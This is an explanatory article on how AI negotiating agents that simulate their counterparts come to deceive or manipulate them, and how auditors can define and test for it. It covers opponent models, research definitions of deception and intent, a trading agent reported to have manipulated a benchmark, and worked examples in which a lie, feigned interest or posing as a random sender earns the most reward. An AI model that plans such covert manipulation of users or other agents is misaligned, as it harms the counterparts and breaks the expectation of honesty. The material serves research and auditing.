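# How AI agents that simulate other agents can come to manipulate them, and how to audit it

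## What does it mean for an AI agent to simulate another agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. When other agents, whether programs or people, share those surroundings, the result of an action depends partly on how they respond. An agent can try to predict those responses before it acts. In counterfactual simulation, for example, a bargaining agent predicts how the other side would answer each of several offers, then makes the offer with the best predicted result. Chess programs have long done something similar with moves, but the possible actions in a negotiation include messages, which can be false. If a false message has the best predicted result, the agent will send it, even if nobody asked it to deceive.

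### Policies, opponent models and games

Suppose a seller's agent is offering a lamp that cost 40 dollars to make, and a buyer's agent has a budget of 70 dollars, which the seller cannot see.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. "Open at 75 and come down by 5 after each refusal" is a policy for the seller. A language model also implements a policy when a developer gives it the transcript and requests the next message. *EpiAgent* (2026), which presents a bargaining agent built on a language model, writes a policy as π(a | h, z), the probability of each action a given the history h of the interaction and the agent's private information z. For the seller, z is the 40 dollars.

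An opponent model is the part of an agent that predicts the other side. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define it as a function that takes in some of the interaction history and returns a prediction, such as the other agent's next action, goal or general style of play. "This buyer will refuse anything above 65" is an output of such a model. The other agent doesn't have to be hostile, and Albrecht and Stone trace the word "opponent" to early work on chess and other competitive games. A rollout is one simulated continuation of the interaction, run to a point where the agent can score it. For example, the seller asks 65, the buyer offers 50, the seller says 58, the buyer accepts, and the profit is 18.

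Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and use these to predict their behaviour. A seller uses it when inferring from a buyer's repeated questions about discounts that the buyer's budget is tight. *EpiAgent* points out that much of the research on language models treats theory of mind as a separate skill to measure or improve. The agent in that paper instead guesses the other side's private information before each action. During training, it earns a reward when the guess helps predict what it observes next, so nobody has to reveal the private information.

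Opponent models also differ in their depth of mentalising, the number of levels of "I think that you think" they contain. A seller that only counts how often buyers accept 60 dollars has a depth of zero. One that represents the buyer's belief that the lamp is worth 60 dollars has a depth of one, and one that represents the buyer's belief about what the seller expects to get has a depth of two. *EpiAgent* stops at a depth of one. More depth can help, at least in simple settings. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) cites an earlier algorithm for repeated games that learned faster when it reasoned one level above the other agents.

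How an agent can gain from predicting another depends on how their interests relate. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Once the buyer and seller have agreed on a sale, setting the lamp's price is zero-sum, because each extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer. In a cooperative game, all the players want the same outcome, as when a shop runs one agent to quote prices and another to check stock, and rewards both on the shop's total profit. The lamp negotiation as a whole is a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. Any price between 40 and 70 leaves both sides better off than no deal, but they disagree on the price. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) regard virtually all real-world strategic interactions of interest as mixed-motive.

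### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Before it speaks, the seller's agent predicts what would happen if it made different offers, such as whether the buyer would accept a price of 60. This is what "counterfactual simulation" means for agents choosing a move. Psychologists would call the question hypothetical, because the future is still open and the imagined offer does not yet contradict any fact.

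An auditor often needs to answer a different question, about the past. Suppose the seller said that another customer was waiting, and the buyer paid 65. To learn whether that sentence made any difference, the auditor has to determine whether the buyer would have paid 65 if the seller had left it out and everything else had been the same.

People answer questions of this second kind all the time, and psychologists have a fairly precise account of how, called the counterfactual simulation model. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, lists three ingredients: a mental model of how the world works, the ability to change one thing in it, and the ability to run the changed version forward. In his standard example, billiard ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To judge whether A caused this, people imagine the scene without A but otherwise unchanged, and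 simulate where B would have gone. Because they can't be sure where that is, the model adds random noise to B's path and repeats the simulation. If B misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model gives a 75% probability that A was the cause.

The evidence for this account is good in the simple scenes where researchers have tested it. Across 18 animations, one group's answers to "would B have missed the gate without A?" correlated at 0.96 with another group's answers to "did A cause B to go through?". Eye-tracking also supports it. When people answered the causal question, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% for people who only had to judge where B ended up.

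A hypothetical question, asked before an event, and a counterfactual question, asked after it, can have different answers even when they concern the same action. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg tested how each relates to causal judgments in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents*. Participants watched a player on a grid take one of two paths towards a star, with ten time steps to reach it, while doors on the paths opened and closed at random. Nobody could know beforehand whether the door on the other path would open. Afterwards everybody could see whether it had, so the question "would the player have won on the other path?" had a much firmer answer. Participants' judgments about whether the player won or lost because of the chosen path correlated at 0.96 with the counterfactual judgments and at only 0.21 with the hypothetical ones. A simpler model that used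 only the final scene also did well (0.90, with a somewhat smaller average error), but it had more adjustable parameters and could not distinguish cases in which the same door opened at different times.

The same lesson applies to audits. Suppose an auditor reruns the lamp negotiation without the sentence about the other customer, but also lets the buyer's language model make all its random draws again. The new result then reflects both the missing sentence and chance, so the auditor is back to answering the hypothetical question.

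A second experiment by Wu and colleagues added a blue agent that could push boxes into or out of a red agent's way. Participants judged whether red succeeded or failed because of blue. Predictions based on what would have happened without blue had a correlation of 0.84 with these judgments, and adding people's inferences about blue's intentions raised it to 0.96. In one trial, blue pushed a box into red's way when another box already blocked the goal, and participants still held blue partly responsible. So human observers tend to blend two separate questions, whether an action made a difference and whether the agent meant it to.

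Simulating what would have happened otherwise also requires choosing a specific alternative. Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues, in *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*, discuss future AI systems that would reconstruct a road accident from video and other evidence, change one factor, such as the car's speed, and simulate the result. "If the driver had not been speeding" does not specify how much slower the car goes, or from what moment. One remedy they describe is to make the smallest change that makes the condition true. The lamp seller example has the same ambiguity. "If the seller had not lied" might mean that the seller kept quiet about other customers or that it admitted there were none, and the buyer could well respond differently to each.

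The third meaning is a technical one, from poker. Counterfactual regret minimisation is an algorithm that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced for large games with hidden cards. Regret here is the amount by which a player would have done better, on average, by always taking some other action at a given decision point. The algorithm plays against itself many times, keeps a running regret for every action at every decision point, and chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret:

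R(I, a) = (1/T) × Σ π₋ᵢ(I) × [u(a at I) − u(current strategy at I)]

I is a decision point as the player sees it, T is the number of rounds played so far, and the sum runs over those rounds. The bracket is the gain from switching to action a. The weight π₋ᵢ(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's moves would lead to I if the player had tried to get there, which is what "counterfactual" refers to. A player that never bluffs with a weak hand never reaches the situations that follow such a bluff. If the weight also included the probability of the player's own moves, those situations would get no weight and the algorithm would learn nothing about them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this as the reason for leaving the player's own probabilities out.

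In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. *OpenSpiel* (2019) credits the method with leading to poker programs that beat top professionals. But the algorithm in this form does not predict any particular opponent or reconstruct any past hand, so its name is not evidence that a program using it models anyone's mind.

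### The four-step loop

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a price-bargaining agent, built at Google Research, that is a clear example of forward-looking simulation. A seller and a buyer, both language models, repeatedly negotiate over an item. The seller's reward is the price minus its cost, the buyer's is its budget minus the price, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. At each of its turns, the seller goes through four steps.

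1. It proposes candidate actions. The language model drafts several strategies, such as a fair split or matching the buyer's concessions, and writes an action for each.
2. It predicts the replies. An auxiliary language model reads the record of earlier rounds, summarises the buyer's habits and plays the buyer's part.
3. It scores the outcomes. The program plays each candidate forward against this stand-in and computes the reward.
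4. It acts on the best. The seller sends the candidate with the highest simulated reward to the real buyer.

Invented numbers for the lamp make the arithmetic visible. To keep it short, the buyer either accepts or walks away.

| Asking price | Predicted chance of a yes | Profit from a yes | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 10% | 35 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 90% | 10 | 9 |

The agent asks for 60. If the opponent model put the chance of a yes at 60 dollars at 30% instead, the expected profit there would drop to 6 and the agent would ask for 50. Nothing about the lamp or the seller's goal has changed, only the prediction. (The first row is a mistake, incidentally. The buyer has 70 dollars and will never pay 75, but the seller does not know that.)

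Liu and colleagues also prove that in their games no single policy is best against every possible opponent, which is the basic reason to predict the particular opponent at hand. Each action consists of a formal proposal and a free-text message, so the loop ranks wording as well as prices. The simulation that serves an agent best is not always its most accurate forecast. When the opponent model is unsure how the buyer would respond, its instructions tilt it slightly towards replies that favour the seller, so that the seller explores more.

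The loop can run in program code, in written reasoning, or inside a trained network. In Liu and colleagues' system, ordinary code runs the loop and calls language models for the individual steps, so a developer could save every candidate, predicted reply and score. One of the simpler prompts in the same paper tells a single model to devise several strategies and evaluate them itself. Any visible simulation is then in the text the model writes before it answers. When the loop runs as computation inside a trained network, it leaves no written trace, and researchers have only limited ways to detect it.

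An agent can also have an opponent model without running the loop. The *EpiAgent* system estimates the other side's private information and then generates an action directly from that estimate. It does not have to compare rollouts when it acts, because training has already shaped which actions go with which estimates. An outside observer could find it hard to tell such an agent from one that simulates.

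### Why it matters now

Until recently, AI systems nearly always conversed with people. In a February 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues expected that to change, because agents that act and adapt by themselves have a competitive advantage and will interact more often as companies deploy more of them. Groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare at the time, though some were already trading financial assets. Hammond and colleagues objected that developers were nonetheless building and testing AI systems in isolation. Testing a seller's agent this way can show how it treats a user, but gives little idea of what it will do to a buyer's agent.

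The report sorts failures among groups of agents into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may cooperate instead, for instance by keeping prices high. Making each agent faithful to its own user does not remove conflict, since the users themselves want different things. The report also argues that greater capability will not necessarily help. Better communication and better reasoning about others should reduce coordination failures, but where the agents' incentives cause the problem, more capable agents may make the results worse.

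Private information strengthens those incentives. The report uses the economists' example of a used car, whose seller knows its condition better than the buyer does. The buyer cannot take the seller's word for it, so even a good car may go unsold, and the seller has a reason to make a bad one look better than it is. In bargaining, each side has to weigh asking for more against the risk of refusal, and a good model of the opponent helps with that. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect AI agents to have incentives to deceive and manipulate other AI agents as well as people, and they suggest that differences in model size and training data could make this easier. They add that agents derived from the same underlying model may find it easier to reason about one another.

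Much of this is an argument from incentives, which the report offers as a reason to run tests with several agents present. The argument has some experimental support. In one of the report's case studies, researchers trained an agent to maximise profit in a simulated financial market, and it learned to manipulate a benchmark, misleading the other traders about market conditions.

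## When does influence on another agent count as manipulation?

The trading agent that misled other traders is easy to classify. Bargaining is harder because every offer and message aims to influence the other side. A seller who opens at 75 dollars hopes to raise the buyer's offer, but few people would call that manipulation. Researchers have defined manipulation in several ways, and their definitions give different results even in ordinary situations.

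### Intentionally causing a false belief

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition that Ward and other colleagues had developed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). It applies to causal games, which are diagrams of a game whose arrows show what affects what. One agent, the sender, deceives another, the target, about a claim if:

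- the sender intentionally causes the target's decision,
- the target believes the claim, and the claim is false,
- the sender does not believe the claim.

The definition of belief refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. Suppose a buyer pays 65 dollars for the lamp after hearing that another customer is waiting. The buyer believes that the customer exists if it would also have paid 65 dollars after seeing the customer, and would have paid less after seeing an empty shop.

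An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have served it just as well had the outcome been guaranteed. Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game between a sender and a target. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the sender knows which. The target sees whether the sender defends or retreats, then decides whether to attack. It wants to attack only a weak sender. The sender earns 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 point for the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium, the sender always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

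A weak sender earns 2 points by defending but only 1 by retreating, because retreating would prompt the target to attack. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak sender would retreat and earn 3. So it defends to prevent the attack. The target then behaves as it would on seeing a strong sender, so it counts as having a false belief, which the sender does not share. By this definition, the weak sender is deceiving the target.

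In this example, every sender defends, so the target learns nothing from seeing a defence, and a rational target still puts the chance of a strong sender at 90%. By defending, the weak sender has only denied the target the information that a retreat would have given.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) works out the intention test in more detail. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intends the payment. He would still light it if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows that he will.

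The test also covers the steps towards a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were certain to be there. By the same reasoning, a lying seller intends the buyer's false belief as well as the higher price, because the seller would not need to mention another customer if the buyer were already convinced that one was waiting.

In simplified notation, an agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

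E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

U is the agent's total reward and E is the expected value. In the war game, always defending earns an average of 2.9 points across strong and weak senders. The honest policy earns 2.8, but it would earn 3.0 if the target were certain not to attack. Y must also be as small as possible, so that it doesn't include side effects along with the real reasons. For example, someone might give to charity only because several benefits together make it worthwhile. They would intend all of those benefits, but not a side effect such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

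### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

An agent can also influence another without causing any false belief. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, take a broader view and treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They were mainly concerned with AI systems that influence people, and they organise existing definitions around four features:

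- **Incentive:** the influence increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system's behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the influence is bad for the person.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine these features into a definition, because each has problems. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never learn to act on it, and an untrained network could, with tiny probability, manipulate someone by chance. A definition without intent would include an agent that tries a covert, harmful message once, at random, while exploring during training. Carroll and colleagues also report that the law on market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United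 Kingdom.

They think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. They call it persuasion if the target knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the target knows about it but does not accept it. It is less clear what has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. That definition works for an assistant that is supposed to serve the user. In the lamp negotiation, however, the buyer knows that the seller wants a high price but doesn't know that the seller invented the other customer.

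*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a different criterion: whether the influence deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason. This does not fit AI negotiators very well, because a buyer's agent that raises its offer after hearing a false claim about a rival customer may still be reasoning soundly. The paper covers such cases by counting deception as a type of manipulation.

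Whether an action harms someone depends on what the result is compared with. Carroll and colleagues discuss one proposal, that an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. A buyer with a budget of 70 dollars who pays 65 because of a lie is 5 dollars better off than with no deal, but 10 dollars worse off than without the lie if an honest seller would have settled for 55. Carroll and colleagues also point out that influence can be the whole purpose of a system, such as one that orders maths exercises so that students learn more.

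### A false belief that pays

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, define deception for agents that maximise reward and model each other to different depths. In their framework an agent has a type, which includes private characteristics such as the lowest price it would accept. A policy π† is deceptive if it meets conditions on motive, belief and results:

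- **Motive:** V(π†) ≥ V(π) for every other policy π. The deceiver expects to earn at least as much as it could in any other way.
- **False belief:** P(θ* | h) ≥ P(θ† | h) for some wrong type θ*, where θ† is the deceiver's real type. For at least part of the interaction, the history h leads the victim to consider a wrong type at least as likely as the real one.
- **Shortfall:** r − E(r̂) < 0. The victim's reward r is lower than the reward it expected on the basis of its beliefs.

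The motive condition suits a theory of ideal planners, but it excludes some lies told by agents who plan poorly. If a seller's lie earns 18 dollars when the best truthful offer would have earned 20, the seller's policy is not deceptive in this sense.

The false-belief formula is also a fairly weak condition on its own. A buyer who starts out thinking two types of seller are equally likely satisfies it before the seller does anything. Alon and colleagues require the deceiver to knowingly cause the false belief, but the inequality does not capture that.

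The shortfall approximates the victim's regret, which the victim cannot observe. Alon and colleagues define this regret by comparing the victim's choice with that of an agent that models others deeply enough to see through the bluff. The victim never learns what that agent would have earned, so they use the victim's own expectations instead.

This approximation can miss a successful lie. When the buyer who has heard about the other customer agrees to pay 65 dollars, it expects to come out 5 dollars ahead, and it does. The buyer's shortfall is therefore zero, even though a buyer who saw through the lie might have paid 55 dollars and come out 15 ahead.

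### Hard cases

The table applies the three accounts to simple versions of six cases. Some verdicts come directly from the papers, and the others follow from the definitions.

| Case | Causal-game definition | Four features | Reward-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feigned interest in an item | Deception | Manipulation | Deception |
| Open threat that the sender would carry out | Not deception | Coercion | Not deception |
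| True but misleading statement | Deception | Manipulation | Deception, if regret is the measure |
| Poker bluff that makes the opponent fold | Deception | Unclear | Depends on what the opponent expects |
| Silence about a reservation price | Depends on the alternative | Probably not manipulation | Usually not deception |
| Steering another agent's learning without a false belief | Not deception | Depends on covertness | Not deception |

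In an example from earlier work that Alon and colleagues cite, a buyer with deeper mentalising feigns interest in an item it does not want. The seller misjudges the buyer's preferences and offers the item the buyer does want at a lower price. The buyer deceives the seller through its actions, without making a false statement.

Suppose the seller's agent openly threatens to give the buyer a bad rating unless the buyer pays 60 dollars, and would carry out the threat. The buyer has no false belief and can see exactly how the seller is influencing it. Carroll and colleagues call this coercion, which leaves the target's decision-making intact but gives it only one acceptable option. Coercion may be just as objectionable as manipulation, but an auditor would look for it differently, since the threat is in the transcript. An empty threat is different, and *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative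 behaviour by language models, classifies it as bluffing when a model exaggerates a threat after writing in its reasoning that it lacks the leverage.

A seller can also mislead by telling the truth. Suppose it truthfully says that two people asked about the lamp yesterday, but leaves out that both decided against buying it. If the buyer concludes that it has competition and raises its offer, the seller has deceived the buyer under the causal-game definition, which does not depend on whether the message is true. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. Checking each message for false statements would therefore miss some deception.

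The accounts can classify a poker bluff differently. The causal-game definition treats it as deception, because a player who folds to a bluff acts as if the other hand were strong and would have called if they had seen that it was weak. But both players agreed to a game in which bluffing is normal. That agreement makes the influence open if the target only has to know that bluffs occur, but not if the target has to know that this particular raise is a bluff.

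Under the reward-based definition, the verdict on bluffing depends on how much of it the opponent expects. In another game from Sahbane and colleagues, the sender tells the target which of three numbers to bet on, and one time in ten the sender can gain by naming a wrong one. Lying on those occasions is a deceptive policy under the causal-game definition. But following the sender's advice is still the target's best policy, and a target who knows the odds correctly expects to win nine times in ten, so on average it has no shortfall. An experienced poker player facing a normal amount of bluffing is in the same position. A user who asks a chatbot for advice has not agreed to any such game, which is a good reason for *CogManip* to treat bluffing there as manipulation.

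Silence about a reservation price, the lowest price a seller would accept, is the most awkward case for the causal-game definition. Suppose the lamp seller's reservation price is 40 dollars, and the buyer guesses 55 and offers 58, but would have offered 45 if it had known. The buyer is acting on a false belief that the seller does not share. The formal test of intent compares an agent's policy with a set of alternatives that somebody has to choose. If the alternative is disclosing the 40 dollars, the seller intended the offer of 58, because it would lose nothing by disclosing if the buyer were going to offer 58 regardless. If the alternative is saying "I'd rather not discuss my costs", the seller probably did not intend it, because the buyer would have made the same offer. If the set includes full disclosure, many ordinary negotiators count as deceivers, like the weak sender in the war game,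 who also deceived by withholding information.

Silence is less likely to count as manipulation under the other accounts. The buyer knows that the seller has a minimum and is keeping it private, so little about the influence is covert. The buyer also has no shortfall if it gets roughly the deal it expected.

Steering another agent's learning, or opponent shaping, raises the opposite problem. Suppose the buyer's agent adjusts its opening offers according to which earlier offers succeeded. The seller refuses every offer below 60 dollars for a month, losing some sales, and the buyer learns to open at 60. The buyer has no false beliefs, since the seller really does refuse low offers. Alon and colleagues describe opponent shaping as "direct manipulation" and group it with deceptive behaviour, although it need not meet their own false-belief condition. On Carroll and colleagues' account, whether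 this is manipulation depends on whether the buyer can tell that the refusals are meant to train it.

Defining manipulation as intentional and covert influence on another agent's choices handles these cases best among the available definitions. This definition includes feigned interest and misleading truths, excludes open threats, and can cover steering an agent's learning. It treats deception as one form of manipulation. Harm is better assessed separately because it depends on a disputed comparison. An incentive helps explain why an agent might manipulate but does not establish that it did. The definition's drawback is that it relies on intent and covertness, the two features hardest to apply to a machine.

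### Can intent and covertness apply to machines?

Many researchers are reluctant to attribute intentions to AI systems. Ward and colleagues report that Murray Shanahan has warned against describing these systems with words like "believes" and "intends", and that another group left intent out of its definition of lying by language models because it considered the concept too unclear. Intent is also hard to identify in practice, because several definitions refer to the agent's goals and its model of the world, and a trained network does not store either in a form that people can read directly.

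Ward and colleagues reply that an observer can test for intent without reading the agent's beliefs and goals. The observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the agent was acting to bring about that outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same result as one based on the agent's beliefs and goals if the agent chooses the best policy in every altered version of the environment and switches policies only when the new one scores strictly higher.

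Intent in this sense does not require human-like thought. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses the draft law's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, uses intent to distinguish a systematic pattern of manipulation from something that happens by chance. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, whatever the systems intend.

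The reply is convincing for simple agents but less so for language models, which satisfy the assumptions only roughly. Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to get emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests the model gave the first answer in order to get the user to seek help.

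In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either explanation is more plausible than the literal reading of the test, which is that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. The added sentence was supposed to fix only one outcome, that the user knew how to make C-4, but it changed other things too. An auditor who applies the test to a negotiating agent has to avoid adding information with similar side effects.

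An agent may well learn to use covert means, even without a concept of covertness, if they lead to a higher reward and nothing in training discourages them. This holds even though it may seem arbitrary to call some influence covert, since almost any message plays on somebody's biases. Measuring covertness is harder. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people whether they were aware of the influence, but note that people may misunderstand how a system works and that the question itself can prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that it sometimes backfires.

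When the target is an AI agent, the behavioural definition of belief suggests another test. Influence could count as covert if the target would have acted differently after observing how the sender chose its message. A buyer's agent that learned why the seller mentioned yesterday's two enquiries would probably lower its offer, so the mention would probably count as covert. The threat of a bad rating would not, because it would work just as well if the target knew its purpose. For the poker bluff, the answer depends on how much the target observes. Players already know that an opponent sometimes bluffs, but a player who learned that this particular raise was a bluff would call.

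## How does simulation lead to a manipulative plan?

An agent that runs the four-step loop scores a false message the same way it scores any other candidate action. An invented example shows when the false message scores highest.

### A lie with the highest score

Agent S and its partner P have to divide three items, A, B and C. S values them at 6, 4 and 0, while P values them at 3, 3 and 4. Neither agent can see the other's values, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. S compares three openings:

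- It describes its values honestly and asks for A. Its opponent model predicts that P will agree and take B and C.
- It describes its values honestly and asks for both A and B. P would see that S was only giving up an item it did not want, so the model predicts a 40% chance of agreement.
- It claims that C is its favourite and offers to "give it up" in return for A and B. The model predicts a 70% chance of agreement.

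| Opening | Chance that P agrees | S's reward if P agrees | S's expected reward | P's reward if P agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, asks for A | 100% | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Honest, asks for A and B | 40% | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Claims to prize C, asks for A and B | 70% | 10 | 7 | 4 |

S tells the lie because it expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 from lying, which is more than the 6 it expects from asking for A. If P accepts, P gets 4 instead of 7.

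The last two openings propose the same division. The lie only changes what P thinks S is giving up, so a one-sided deal looks like a compromise. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson point out in *The Misrepresentation Game* that human negotiators tell each other what they are thinking, use this to judge whether an exchange is fair, and also lie. An AI partner that learned to bargain from human examples could well judge offers the same way.

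The lie earns S more than the honest opening only if P accepts it more than 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the opponent model is wrong and the true rate is 50%, the lie earns S an average of only 5, and P's average reward drops to 2. An agent that compares many messages is especially prone to such errors, because the highest-scoring message is often one whose chances the model has overestimated.

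The break-even point also depends on what S gets after a refusal. If S could go back to the honest division, the lie would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, and it would beat the honest opening even if P hardly ever accepted it.

Researchers worked out advantageous lies of this kind by hand long before language models existed. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a 1996 paper, describes two agents that have to rearrange some blocks and negotiate over who does which part of the work. One of them claims to want less than it really does. It could achieve its claimed goal alone with only 2 units of work, so it appears to gain nothing from a joint plan in which it does 2 units. The other agent therefore does all the rest, and gains 2 from the plan. The liar's real gain is 6. It would also gain 6 by making up a different goal, and both lies work under all four negotiation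 procedures that the paper considers. An agent that simulates its partner can find such lies by search, without a person working them out.

### From belief to reward

Alon and colleagues explain in general terms why such lies increase an agent's reward. They divide the effect of an agent's policy on its reward into two parts. The immediate effect is the reward the agent gets in the current round, given how the other agent already behaves. The gradual effect is the reward it gets later because the other agent has changed its behaviour in response.

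Planning matters because an action can bring a loss now but a gain later. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), a buyer accepts such a loss when it feigns interest in an item it doesn't want. The buyer first walks to one of two fruits and eats it, losing one point per step. The seller watches, then sets prices for a second purchase.

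Suppose each step a buyer walks takes away one point. An orange worth 9.5 points to the buyer is nine steps away, and an apple worth 0.5 is one step away. Fetching the orange earns 0.5 and fetching the apple loses 0.5, so a buyer that ignored the seller would fetch the orange. But the seller would infer from the long walk that the orange is worth at least 9 to the buyer, and would charge almost that much for the next one. If the buyer fetches the apple and the seller then charges only 6 for an orange, the buyer gives up one point now and gains about three later. In the simulations, when the apple was within about two steps, buyers that modelled the seller's beliefs chose it whichever fruit they preferred. These buyers only maximised the value of the fruit minus the points they spent to get it. Unlike agents in some earlier research, they received no bonus for hiding what they wanted.

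For an agent S dealing with a partner P, the part of the gradual effect that runs through P's beliefs can be written as a chain of derivatives. In simplified notation, for the next round:

effect on S's later reward = Σ u(a) × ∂P(a)/∂π_P × ∂π_P/∂b_P × ∂b_P/∂π_S

The chain is easiest to read from right to left:

- **∂b_P/∂π_S** is how much P's belief about S changes when S changes its policy. If P updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, S can calculate this.
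- **∂π_P/∂b_P** is how much P's policy changes with that belief. P works out again which actions look best, now from different premises.
- **∂P(a)/∂π_P** is how much the new policy changes the probability that P takes a particular action a, such as accepting an offer.
- **u(a)** is S's reward if P takes that action. The sum runs over all of P's possible actions.

The three-item example fits this pattern. Suppose an honest statement leaves P certain that S does not want C, the lie makes P 60% confident that S does want C, and each percentage point of confidence adds half a point to the chance that P accepts. The lie then raises that chance by 30 points, from 40% to 70%. An acceptance is worth 10 to S, so the change in belief is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

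Because the terms multiply, the effect is zero if any of them is zero. So an agent can't gain anything this way from a partner whose beliefs never change or don't affect its actions. Alon and colleagues add that the effect of any one action usually weakens in later rounds, because the partner keeps observing and revising its beliefs.

Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, turn a similar chain into a training method for hidden-role games, in which players have to work out who is on whose side. An observer who sees an agent take action a updates its belief about the agent's role z as follows:

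new b(z) = π(a | z) × b(z) / Σ π(a | z′) × b(z′)

Here b(z) is the probability that the observer assigns to role z, and π(a | z) is the probability that a player in that role would take the action. The sum runs over all possible roles. A separate network, called a critic, learns to predict the agent's reward from observers' beliefs. The method then traces the beliefs through several updates and adjusts the agent's policy towards actions that lead to beliefs for which the critic predicts high reward.

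Undecided observers are the easiest to influence, because a small change in the agent's behaviour shifts their beliefs much more than it shifts the beliefs of observers who are nearly certain. If b is the probability an observer assigns to a role after seeing the agent's action, the derivative of b with respect to the logarithm of the action's probability in that role is b(1 − b). This is 0.25 when b is 50% but only about 0.01 when b is 99%.

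An earlier method gave agents an explicit reward for hiding their roles. Sane and colleagues use only the game's reward, and they report better results than with that method or a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, especially in mixed-motive games. All the players share one policy network, so an agent has a good idea of how others will interpret its actions, an advantage that a negotiator meeting a stranger would lack.

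### Twelve rounds of the ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues apply their account to a simulated ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round.

The receiver has a mentalising depth of zero. It assumes the sender is one of three simple types, none of which models the receiver. One type makes random offers. The other two want to keep a minimum share, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. Both open with offers close to zero and raise them after a refusal. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to infer which type it faces, then plans accordingly. Against a sender with a minimum, it refuses low offers until they improve. Against a random sender, refusing would not improve the next offer, so it accepts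 any offer.

The sender has a depth of one, so it can simulate how each offer would change the receiver's beliefs and what the receiver would do next. It also has a minimum share of 0.1 or 0.5. Planning over all the remaining rounds, it finds that its best policy is to pass as a random sender:

1. It opens with a relatively high offer, which a simple sender with a minimum would be very unlikely to make.
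2. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and that it has no influence over them.
3. The sender cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver goes on accepting them.

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail from a similar version of the game. The depth-one sender's first offer was between 0.1 and 0.4, while the simple senders with a minimum opened at zero. The depth-one sender then kept making the smallest offer that the receiver would accept.

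A person would probably grow suspicious after six tiny offers in a row, but the receiver doesn't, because a random sender chooses each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability. Any particular sequence of six low offers is as likely as any other sequence of six, so the receiver has no reason to give up its theory that the sender is random. It cannot correctly conclude that the sender is pretending to be random, because none of the three types of sender it considers makes plans about what the receiver believes.

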